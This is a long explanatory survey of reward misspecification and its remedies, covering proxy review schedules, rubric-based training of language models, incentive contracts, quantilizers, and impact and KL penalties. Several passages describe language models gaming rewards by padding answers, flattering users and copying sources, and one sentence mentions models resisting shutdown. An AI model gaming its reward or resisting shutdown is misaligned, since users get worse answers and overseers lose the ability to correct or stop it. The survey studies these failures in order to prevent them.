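The new signal appears to have made an existing problem worse, but this was not a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

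### What separated the measures that helped

The cases differ in what the new measure did to behaviour that was already earning too much reward:

| Added measure | Existing shortcut | Effect on the shortcut's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length head, later discarded | Padding the answer | Removes most of it | Less padding, but other hacking remained |
| Attribute heads trained with an overall score | Exploiting errors in the overall score | Corrects some of the errors | Less hacking in the tests |
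| Human-preference reward for images | Leaving out the background | Lowers it | Less hacking, and later |
| More judges | Exploiting errors that judges share | Little or none | Late collapse remained |
| More criteria for what to include | Adding material | Raises it | Loss moved to conciseness, relevance and correctness |
| User ratings | Agreeing with the user | Raises it | More flattery |

The helpful measures reduced the reward for an existing shortcut. An empty background lowers a picture's HPS score, whereas each added criterion that requires a fact gives the model another incentive to write a longer medical answer. This would also explain why the number of measures was a poor predictor of the outcome. One extra reward improved the images, but about 26 criteria per prompt did not protect the medical answers.

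The accuracy and weight of each signal also mattered. Weak attribute heads made a good overall score worse, and the user ratings did harm partly because they reduced the weight on a better signal.

This comparison is retrospective, and the studies used different models and different definitions of harm. None varied a new measure's effect on a known shortcut while keeping the measure's accuracy and weight the same. But a designer can check that effect before training by editing sample answers to imitate the shortcut and scoring them again. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the needless high-risk test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points under the rubrics with failure clauses, while the ordinary rubrics failed to penalise it. OpenAI could have compared candid and flattering replies this way, but only if somebody had thought to test for flattery.

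## Adding missing criteria while training runs

A list of attributes need not be complete if somebody corrects it before the damage becomes large. OpenAI did this by hand when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and promised new tests for flattery. Other researchers have tried to build correction into training, so that the reward changes while the system is learning. Whether this works depends largely on how much the system changes between corrections and on which problems the people or programs making them can detect.

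### Replacing the proxy at intervals

In the model described so far, a person sets the proxy once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a version in which the person reviews it at regular intervals. At each review, the person sees every state the world has passed through, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. The robot optimises its current proxy until the next review. No single proxy covers all the attributes, but the person can change which ones are missing.

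Reviews alone do not guarantee that people end up better off. In each unit of time, a robot could raise a listed attribute by a small amount ε and lower an omitted one by 1/ε. With ε at 0.01, the recommender would gain 0.01 of revenue and lose 100 of diversity, if diversity could fall that far. However short the interval between reviews, some ε makes people worse off before the next one. Proposition 3 therefore states that a person who prepares for the worst possible robot should switch it off at once, for a gain of zero.

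To get a more useful result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it never moves to a state if another possible state would score at least as well on the proxy, change at least one attribute less, and change no attribute more. An efficient recommender may still cut diversity, but only when that allows more revenue or engagement.

By Theorem 3, the person should list in the proxy the J attributes with the highest sensitivity (the utility that people gain per unit of resource). The proxy should value these attributes as people do when the other attributes stay at their present levels. If the listed attributes have strictly higher sensitivities than the rest, every efficient gain in the proxy close to the starting state is also a gain in true utility.

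The reason is that resources move from places where they do less good to places where they do more. Suppose each listed sensitivity exceeds each unlisted one by at least g, and the robot moves m units of resource into the listed attributes. Then

gain in true utility ≥ g × m − k × d²,

where d is the largest change in any attribute and k is a constant. The last term allows for the sensitivities changing along the way. For small moves it is negligible, and for large ones it can cancel the gain.

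Proposition 4 derives a speed limit from this. Between reviews, a robot can travel at most its top speed multiplied by the interval. If that distance keeps it inside the region where Theorem 3 holds, people are better off after every interval.

Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses all of the available resource. The sensitivities are 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for the other two, so the person lists revenue and quality. The recommender then raises each of them by 1 a week:

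| Week | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.0 | 16.0 |

A person who reviews every two weeks finds all four sensitivities equal in week 4 and stops the recommender at the best possible state. If the person reviews every three weeks instead, revenue and quality still have the higher sensitivity in week 3, so the person leaves the list alone, and by week 6 the whole gain is gone. If the person then lists diversity and well-being instead of revenue and quality, the recommender can make the same swing in the opposite direction.

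The guarantee also no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, where J is the number of attributes the proxy can hold. This can happen before the best state is reached. Suppose J is 2, and revenue, quality and diversity, all at 4, tie for the highest sensitivity while well-being is at 7.2. If the person lists two of the tied attributes, the recommender may take resource from the third instead of from well-being, and that transfer brings no benefit.

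Proposition 5 removes this obstacle with a stronger assumption, that the robot holds every unlisted attribute exactly where it is. At each review, the person lists the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot can trade only between those two. If it completes each trade before the next review, the example goes like this:

| Attributes listed | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
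|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| Revenue, well-being | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Quality, well-being | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 19.8 |
| Diversity, revenue | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

True utility never falls, and it can still rise whenever sensitivities differ. The process therefore converges on a state where all sensitivities are equal and all resources are used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume here that utility has no increasing returns and that the set of possible states is convex, and these assumptions make that state the best one. A proxy with only two attributes at a time can thus do as well as a complete list.

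Neth replies that this account assumes the person knows too much. The person must list different attributes in different states, so every attribute must be measurable in principle. But people use proxies precisely because some attributes are not measurable. Finding an attribute's sensitivity is even harder, because it means measuring the attribute's effect on true utility. A robot also can't easily hold an attribute constant if nobody can measure it.

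This is a strong objection to Proposition 5 as a practical recipe. It is somewhat weaker against the general idea, because choosing the list requires only ranking the sensitivities, and people can often tell which of two things they are short of without measuring either. Neth himself accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avoid the failure.

### Robots that detect a missing feature

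The person at the review still has to discover that an attribute belongs on the list. Robotics researchers worked on this problem before rubrics became a common way to train language models. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk and scores its path by two features, the cup's height and tilt. If a person pushes the arm, the robot can treat the push as evidence about how to weight each feature. But if the person pushes the arm sideways to keep the coffee away from a laptop, the push changes neither height nor tilt, so no set of weights explains it. A robot that assumes its feature list is complete will still adjust the weights, and so learn something false about what the person wants.

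In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues had a robot estimate how well its known features could explain each correction a person made by pushing it. Pushing takes effort, so a push that would not increase the reward under any weighting of those features suggests that the features are inadequate. The robot then has low confidence in its interpretation and changes its reward very little.

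This avoids the false lesson but teaches the robot nothing about laptops. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), by Bobu and co-authors, a robot that cannot explain a correction asks the person to guide its arm from places where the unknown feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it is weak. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along each of these paths. The robot adds that quantity to its features and works out its weight from people's corrections. In the experiments, these rewards carried over to new situations better than rewards a network learned from full demonstrations of the task.

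A later method, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), uses a language model to name features. It alternates between proposing features that might explain a person's demonstrations and fitting weights to those features. It can add a missing feature without asking anyone, whereas the earlier methods need someone who is watching the arm and cares about the laptop. This saves people effort, but the demonstrations must still contain behaviour that the existing features fail to explain.

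### Criteria from comparing answers

A rubric is easier to extend than a robot's features, because a new criterion is just another sentence for the grader to check. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a wider move from fixed criteria to ones that adapt as models change. In Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues' *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a difference between two answers to the same prompt triggers a new criterion.

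Each comparison pairs an answer from the model in training with one from a control, which is either the original model or the version from the previous training step. A second language model, o3-mini, reads both answers and the existing rubric, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to look for what separates helpful answers from ones that game the system, and to base every criterion on something in one of the answers. By default it compares eight pairs for each prompt. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria are added to the original rubric before the model updates.

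Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this. One usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. They score the same until a comparison produces a criterion that distinguishes them.

The case for adding criteria rests on a short piece of mathematics. If true utility is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the direction of a training step is at most

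G × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria),

where G measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its settings. If the missing criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, finding the most important one halves the bound from 10G to 5G. The result assumes that the listed criteria already have the right weights and that the grader marks them correctly. It also covers one step at a time, so a small error that always points the same way could still do a lot of damage over a long training run. Rezaei and colleagues present their method as a way to tighten the bound and do not claim that it recovers every criterion.

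The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts and on expert questions in science and mathematics, all with human-written rubrics. Adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over training on those rubrics alone, across the researchers' own tests and public benchmarks. The rubrics in their own tests contained none of the added criteria, so the model could not score well on those tests just by satisfying those criteria. But the rubric scores would not reflect a quality that the people who wrote the rubrics had also forgotten.

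The choice of control affects which faults the method can find. If answers get slightly more padded at every step, successive versions of the model will look almost the same, but a comparison with the original would reveal the change. Rezaei and colleagues nevertheless found that the previous version worked about as well as the original, or better. Neither control helps with a fault that the original model already had, since both answers will usually share it.

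### Rules against observed faults

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write an initial rubric for each question, which stays in force throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads a group of the agent's answers, including what the agent found in its searches, and proposes positive criteria, which reward strengths or new information that the rubric does not yet mention, and negative criteria, which penalise bad habits that several answers share. For example, the agent might copy passages word for word from its sources because this raises its citation score, and a negative criterion can cancel that gain.

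To keep the list short, the method scores the group of answers on all the added criteria and discards any on which every answer scores the same. Of the rest, it keeps only those with the highest standard deviations. Discarding uniform criteria doesn't affect that training step, because the algorithm reinforces answers that score above their group's average, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answers do. But it may cause problems later. Once a negative criterion has stopped the copying, all answers pass it and the method can drop it, so copying could return until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

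The ranking also favours common faults over rare ones. Among pass-or-fail criteria of equal weight, one that four of eight answers fail has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single answer fails has 0.33. If the common fault is clumsy formatting and the rare one is dangerous advice, the formatting criterion may be kept and the safety criterion dropped.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains of 6.4 to 16 points on each. The training also included separate rewards for format, searching and citations. This before-and-after comparison shows that training with evolving rubrics can work well, but not how much of the gain came from changing the rubrics during training.

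### Rewording and reweighting

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) changes the rubric during training but adds no requirements to it. It addresses judges that give credit for things an answer does not contain. In one test, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as correct and deleted everything that satisfied one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.

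Credit of this kind can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer. Suppose one answer scores 0.6 and another 0.5, but 0.2 of the first score is undeserved. Training will favour the first answer, although with correct marking it would have scored 0.4 and ranked below the second.

Part of the remedy is stricter marking. The judge gives each criterion three scores and counts only the lowest. The scores cover whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether there is evidence to support it. The rubric also changes at the end of each training stage. A separate grading pass finds which groups of criteria the model fails most often, and those groups then gain weight, with limits so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one. A language model also rewrites vague criteria. For instance, "considers the patient's location" could become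 "asks for the patient's location", which is harder to satisfy with a general remark about regional differences. Fan and Yoon accept a new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a further review confirms that the requirement has not changed.

Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, was 6 to 20 points higher across three small models than after ordinary training with a fixed rubric. On the hard HealthBench questions, one of the models scored 13.0 with the full method. Freezing both the wording and the weights reduced this to about 9.9.

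Training a new model on the finished rubric from the start gave only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. If that result holds up, much of the benefit comes from correcting the rubric as the model makes each kind of mistake. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

MetaRubric mainly addresses bad measurement and wrong weights. Every revision must preserve the original requirement, so a quality missing at the start is still missing at the end.

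### Looking for gaps before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to find omissions before the model can exploit them. The system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written for a prompt. An attacker, also a language model, then writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious defect. For example, if a rubric requires only the capital of France, the attacker can answer "Paris, which is in Asia".

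An attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect seriously harms it. A repair program then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are still intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, the strongest competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a full answer, perhaps because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average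 in one set of tests, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

The researchers then trained three small models with these rubrics and compared them with models trained on four other kinds of generated rubric. RubricArmor's models did best on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that corrected for length or style. This suggests that the models did not score higher by padding their answers. The researchers acknowledge that this is indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they did not track whether any particular shortcut appeared during training.

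In the main experiments, the same language model served as attacker, judge of defects, repairer and reviewer, so a defect the model does not detect can pass through every stage. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when their members share an error.

### Losses that nobody notices in time

RubricArmor finds some faults before training has rewarded them, but it still needs a model to recognise the fault in a trial answer. The other methods can find a fault only after it appears in a real answer. In every case, a person or a program has to detect a loss before the reward can change, and some losses are hard to detect in time.

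A delay in the evidence can do as much harm as a long gap between reviews. Suppose a person reviews the recommender every week, but figures for diversity and well-being arrive three weeks late. In week 5, the person sees revenue at 6 and diversity still at 6.4, so the list appears to be right. The first sign that the list needs changing comes in week 6, when the true total has already fallen back to 16. Neth points out that the effects of optimising a proxy may be delayed, and that people may not know what caused a decline once they see it. For example, well-being might have dropped because of the recommender or because of a recession.

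The rubric methods miss other losses because they compare or grade individual answers. They can detect a padded paragraph or an invented citation, but a year of agreeable advice could make someone less willing to listen to friends without any single answer looking worse than the alternative. No comparison would then produce a criterion against this harm.

Even prompt detection may come too late if the loss is permanent. The interactive results assume that the robot can always move resources back, so a person who has let diversity fall too far can add it to the criteria at the next review and recover it. But if the robot has already broken some vases, adding a criterion for breakages protects only the vases that are left.

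## Protecting attributes that nobody listed

To prevent a permanent loss, a designer needs a method that works before anyone has named the missing attribute. The designer can make the system pursue the listed attributes less aggressively, so that it takes less from everything else, or make it leave the rest of the world roughly as it was. Economists studied the first approach long before AI researchers did, because employers also pay for measurable work while hoping that employees will do other work that is hard to measure.

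### Smaller bonuses for measured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A bonus may make teachers work harder, but it may also make them neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a teacher divides effort between tested skills and untested ones, and the school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

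α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on tested skills, and B₂ is the same for untested skills. The C terms describe how quickly each kind of work becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it or of the other kind. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of tested effort. The denominator reduces the bonus if test scores are noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

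If scores measure tested effort perfectly, the denominator is 1, and the best bonus is the value of tested effort minus the value of the untested effort it displaces. Suppose tested effort is worth 10 (B₁) and untested effort is worth 8 (B₂). The bonus should be 10 if the two don't compete, 6 if each unit of tested effort displaces half a unit of untested effort, and 2.8 if it displaces 0.9. If untested effort is worth 12 instead of 8, the last figure becomes −0.8, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation.

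The best bonus can also be zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and to take care, but can easily check only the timing. They assume that careless work is worth nothing, and that the builder is content to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. On a fixed wage, the builder will split those hours as the homeowner asks. But if speed earns any bonus, the builder spends every hour on speed, and the job becomes worthless. This may be why home improvement contracts rarely reward finishing on time.

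*Teacher Incentives*, by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010), describes a field experiment in Kenya that directly tested the dispute about teachers. Half of 100 primary schools, chosen at random, could win prizes for exam results. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a teacher's monthly salary. By the second year, pupils in these schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but no better on other exams. Teachers held more test preparation sessions but set no more homework, and they were still absent about 20% of the time. The gains disappeared after the prizes ended, so the prizes produced little lasting learning. The experiment doesn't show that they damaged the rest of the teachers' work, since attendance and homework didn't get worse.

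### From contracts to reward functions

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare a reward function to an employment contract. Contracts leave things out because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some kinds of conduct. Reward designers face much the same difficulties, so we should expect them to omit things routinely. For example, a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room.

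The longer version, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), applies the multitask result to a self-driving car. It is fairly easy to reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. A designer may therefore do better to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, or even to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

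This advice needs care because an AI system may not respond to a small bonus as a teacher does. A teacher on a fixed wage willingly does some unmeasured work, but an untrained network has no such inclination. Shrinking the whole reward doesn't change which policy is best. If every score for the cleaning robot is a tenth of what it was, the direct path still beats the detour, by 4.0 points to 3.8. A weaker reward changes the best policy only if it is weighed against something else, such as another reward term or a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour.

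Economic theory also offers ways to protect unmeasured work without changing the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can restrict what employees may do when their performance is hard to judge. They also show that employers can benefit from giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. An AI designer could similarly keep a robot out of the room with the vases, or give a system trained on speed no control over anything that needs care. Each measure stops attributes from competing, but only in the choices that the designer has separated.

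Designers can also reward the agent for something much broader than its task. Economists describe this as selling the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears the losses from whatever the contract left out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad publicity. When Google's software tagged black people as gorillas, the company probably did worse on all of these measures. A broad measure can reflect such harm even if nobody listed offensive tags as a fault. But it would protect users only as far as their treatment affects the company's results, and the signal could come too late or be too weak for the system to learn which tag was wrong.

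### Rewards with a target

Many of the brain's innate signals have a target level. Water is rewarding to a thirsty animal, but after enough of it the reward disappears. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, turned this into a reward function. An animal has a setpoint hᵢ* for each internal quantity hᵢ, such as temperature or blood glucose, and its drive is its distance from all the setpoints together:

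D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The reward for an action is the fall in D that it causes. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single quantity, D is the square of the shortfall. An animal 3 units short of water gets a reward of 5 for the first unit it drinks, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. A fourth unit takes it past the setpoint and gives a reward of −1.

The animal also can't gain by making itself thirsty in order to drink. It loses as much reward by moving away from the setpoint as it gains by returning, and discounting makes the later gain worth less than the earlier loss. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal with a discount factor below 1 maximises its reward by keeping its discounted future deviations as small as possible.

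With such a reward, the proxy stops rising at the setpoint, so Theorem 1 on omitted attributes no longer applies. Suppose the recommender's four attributes start at 4 and the designers set a target of 5.5 for revenue and quality. The system can reach both targets with resource to spare and then gains nothing by reducing diversity or well-being, so the total stays at 19. But if the targets are 7, only 2 units of the shared resource remain, which allows diversity and well-being to be at 1 each, and the total is 16, the same as at the start. A setpoint therefore protects unlisted attributes only if the target is modest enough. Even then, the reward gives the system no incentive to preserve them. Because the system gains by reaching the target sooner, a robot with a target for dust might still break a vase to save time.

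Nick Bostrom further objected in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent required to make exactly a million paperclips never becomes completely certain it has succeeded, so it can keep using resources to recount them, check the counting equipment and guard against errors. The same applies to a heating system that loses points according to the square of the room temperature's distance from 20 degrees. If the temperature varies around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the average loss is 0.01 points. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 degrees removes nearly all of that loss. The gain is tiny, but a system that gives no weight to anything else would accept any damage to unlisted attributes to obtain it.

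Counting every temperature between 19 and 21 as perfect doesn't fully solve this, because the system can still try to raise its chance of staying in that range from 99.99% to 99.999%. A penalty for using resources can outweigh the benefit of such efforts, provided it covers the resources the system actually uses. The objection matters most for systems with very many options, unlike an ordinary thermostat, which can only switch the heating on and off.

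### Choosing among the better options

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits the search instead of the reward. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the things a human worker might do, ranks them by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction q. Cross and colleagues analyse catastrophes that occur as optimising power grows without limit, and they recommend designs of this kind over relying on training alone.

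If π₀(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer uses

π(a) = π₀(a)/q for actions in the top fraction q, and 0 for all others.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm that can't be negative, whether or not anyone has thought of it, this gives

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base distribution.

If ordinary cleaners break a vase in one room out of 1,000, a robot that chooses at random from the best tenth of their routes will break one in at most 10 rooms out of 1,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know that vases matter. But if the robot chooses from only the best thousandth (q = 0.001), the limit rises to all 1,000 rooms and no longer protects the vases.

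The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If people already cause a harm often, or if a rare harm is catastrophic, multiplying its probability by 10 may be unacceptable. The guarantee weakens over a sequence of decisions, because a system that chooses from the top tenth ten times in a row could make one particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely. Choosing whole plans instead of single actions avoids this, but a good base distribution over long plans is harder to find.

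Developers already do something similar when they generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 has a hidden fault that always earns the top score, the highest-scoring of 405 answers will have that fault about a third of the time. Experiments with large n, such as those in which the gold score fell, are therefore weak evidence against mild selection, but they show how quickly the protection disappears as developers select more strongly.

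### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes "chill optimization", in which people let a system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when true utility starts to fall, and then try to construct a better proxy. They don't have to measure every attribute, or even know which one is falling, as long as they can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall. If people notice the recommender's decline only after true utility has dropped by one point, they still stop it at 18.7, well above the starting value of 16.

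Neth doesn't claim this always leaves people better off, since true utility could fall from the first step. Institutions may also have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI system might resist being switched off. He cites some evidence of such resistance in language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks making a system accept shutdown is easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

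This method works better for slow declines than for sudden ones, such as the abrupt drops in Pan and colleagues' larger networks or the early losses from rubric training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

A stopping rule can also work without anyone observing the harm. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat rewards as directions in a space of possible behaviour. If the true reward differs from the proxy by an angle of at most θ, any step at an angle of less than 90° − θ to the proxy increases both rewards. Training should stop when no such step remains.

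In the recommender example, people value all four attributes equally, so their direction is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is 45° from the proxy's direction of (1, 1, 0, 0). While there is spare resource, the system moves in the proxy's direction. When the spare resource runs out, the system has to reduce diversity and well-being, and its direction turns about 55° away from the proxy. The rule stops it there, at 19.7, without the designer having to say which attributes were missing. The designer does need an upper limit on how wrong the proxy could be. Setting that limit too low permits harm, and setting it too high stops training while there are still safe gains to make.

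### Leaving everything else as it was

The other approach is to let the system pursue its task fully but prevent it from changing the rest of the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the ideal case in Proposition 2. Let J stand for the listed attributes and K for the unlisted ones. The designer sets the proxy to

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾),

which is the value people would place on the listed attributes if the others stayed at their starting levels. If the robot does hold them there, then the proxy equals true utility in every state the robot can reach. Each gain in one is an equal gain in the other, however hard the robot optimises.

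For the recommender, diversity and well-being stay at 4 while revenue and quality rise to 5.8 each, and true utility settles at 19.7. But the method gives up any improvement that requires a trade. If revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, there is no spare resource, so the recommender can't improve anything and true utility stays at 16, below the best possible total of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how difficult it is to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant. In practice, researchers restrict changes to the world as a whole. An impact penalty subtracts a measure of change from the reward:

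R(s) − β × d(s, s_b).

Here s_b is a baseline, often the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing; d is the distance from it, and β is the strength of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the likely states of the world with and without the agent. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced a version called relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach. A broken vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so breaking it incurs a penalty even if the reward doesn't mention vases.

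The direct path earns only 2 points more than the detour, so any penalty above 2 makes the robot walk around the vase, even if the penalty is below the vase's true value of 30 points. If breaking the vase saved 40 minutes instead of 2, the penalty would have to exceed 40. A designer who makes β large enough for every such case may get a robot that won't move the furniture to clean behind it.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested a related penalty in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agent lost points for actions that changed its ability to earn a second, randomly generated reward. In a game with living patterns that were easy to destroy, the agent completed its task with fewer side effects when it faced this penalty. A penalty based on a random goal can apparently protect some of the things a designer forgot, because breaking things often affects what an agent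 can do later. But it may not protect an attribute such as a reader's trust, which could decline without changing the agent's options.

The choice of baseline can create problems. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as an impact. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

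### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Language models have a more natural baseline. Even before reinforcement learning, a pretrained model's ordinary answers have many qualities that no reward lists. Developers usually try to preserve them by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

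Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the new model's. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β). A quality unrelated to the reward therefore stays as common as before.

If a quality conflicts with the reward, how much of it survives depends on β. Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers are rude, and rude answers earn an extra 0.5 points because they are shorter. Training raises the share of rude answers to 8% if β is 1, and to 89% if β is 0.1. The size of the reward relative to β corresponds to the bonus in the multitask model, and the starting model's habits correspond to the work a teacher does without a bonus.

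*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error, and shows that this protection fails when the error has a heavy tail. This means that, among the starting model's outputs, large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policy then earns an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while true utility is no higher than before.

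The following calculation shows how. With a heavy tail, let the chance of an error larger than x be 1/x² (for x above 1). With a light tail, let it be e⁻ˣ. The new policy takes outputs with extreme errors and makes them slightly less rare:

| Share of outputs with extreme errors | KL divergence | Rise in reward, heavy tail | Rise in reward, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one in a trillion to one in 1,000 | 0.020 | 2,000 | 0.03 |
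| From one in a quintillion (10¹⁸) to one in 10,000 | 0.003 | 200,000 | 0.004 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the second policy has a lower KL divergence from the starting model but still gets 100 times as much undeserved reward. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and original probabilities, and the logarithm grows too slowly to offset errors this large. The χ² measure in *Correlated Proxies* averages the ratio itself, which gives about a million for the first policy and 10 billion for the second. But that paper's guarantee requires rewards with a finite standard deviation, and this heavy-tailed error doesn't have one.

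Kwa and colleagues also found that errors in open-source reward models were consistent with light tails, so this failure may not explain the reward hacking seen so far. They proved that a KL penalty can work well with light tails if the error is also independent of true utility. An omitted attribute that competes with the listed ones breaks that independence, because the highest-scoring outputs then tend to have less of it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, and its effect resembled that of stopping early.

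### Inferring what people left unsaid

A human worker avoids breaking the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's implied terms, which courts, customs and a sense of shame help enforce. They propose building AI systems that can fill gaps in a reward by consulting the same norms. Two older methods try to fill some of these gaps with statistical inference.

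Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the written reward w̃ as evidence about the intended reward w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w).

The term P(w̃ | w) is the probability that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃. It is higher if w̃ leads to good behaviour, judged by w, in the training environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer writes rewards for grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava. There was no lava in training, so a designer who hated lava and one who loved it would have been equally likely to write the same reward. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the reward.

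The robot then needs a cautious way to act on that uncertainty. If a shortcut across lava saves 2 points but lava might be worth anything from −10 to 10, the worst result is −8, and a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long way round. In the experiments, such robots largely avoided lava. The same caution would keep a robot away from harmless carpet that it had never seen. The method can make up for a value the designer forgot, but only if the robot's sensors can distinguish lava from dirt.

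*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and co-authors, finds evidence in the way people have already arranged their surroundings. If an intact vase stands in a busy room, people have presumably been walking around it. The method considers what people might have done in the past and asks which preferences make the present state likely:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past actions and states ending in s₀ | θ),

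where θ stands for a possible set of preferences.

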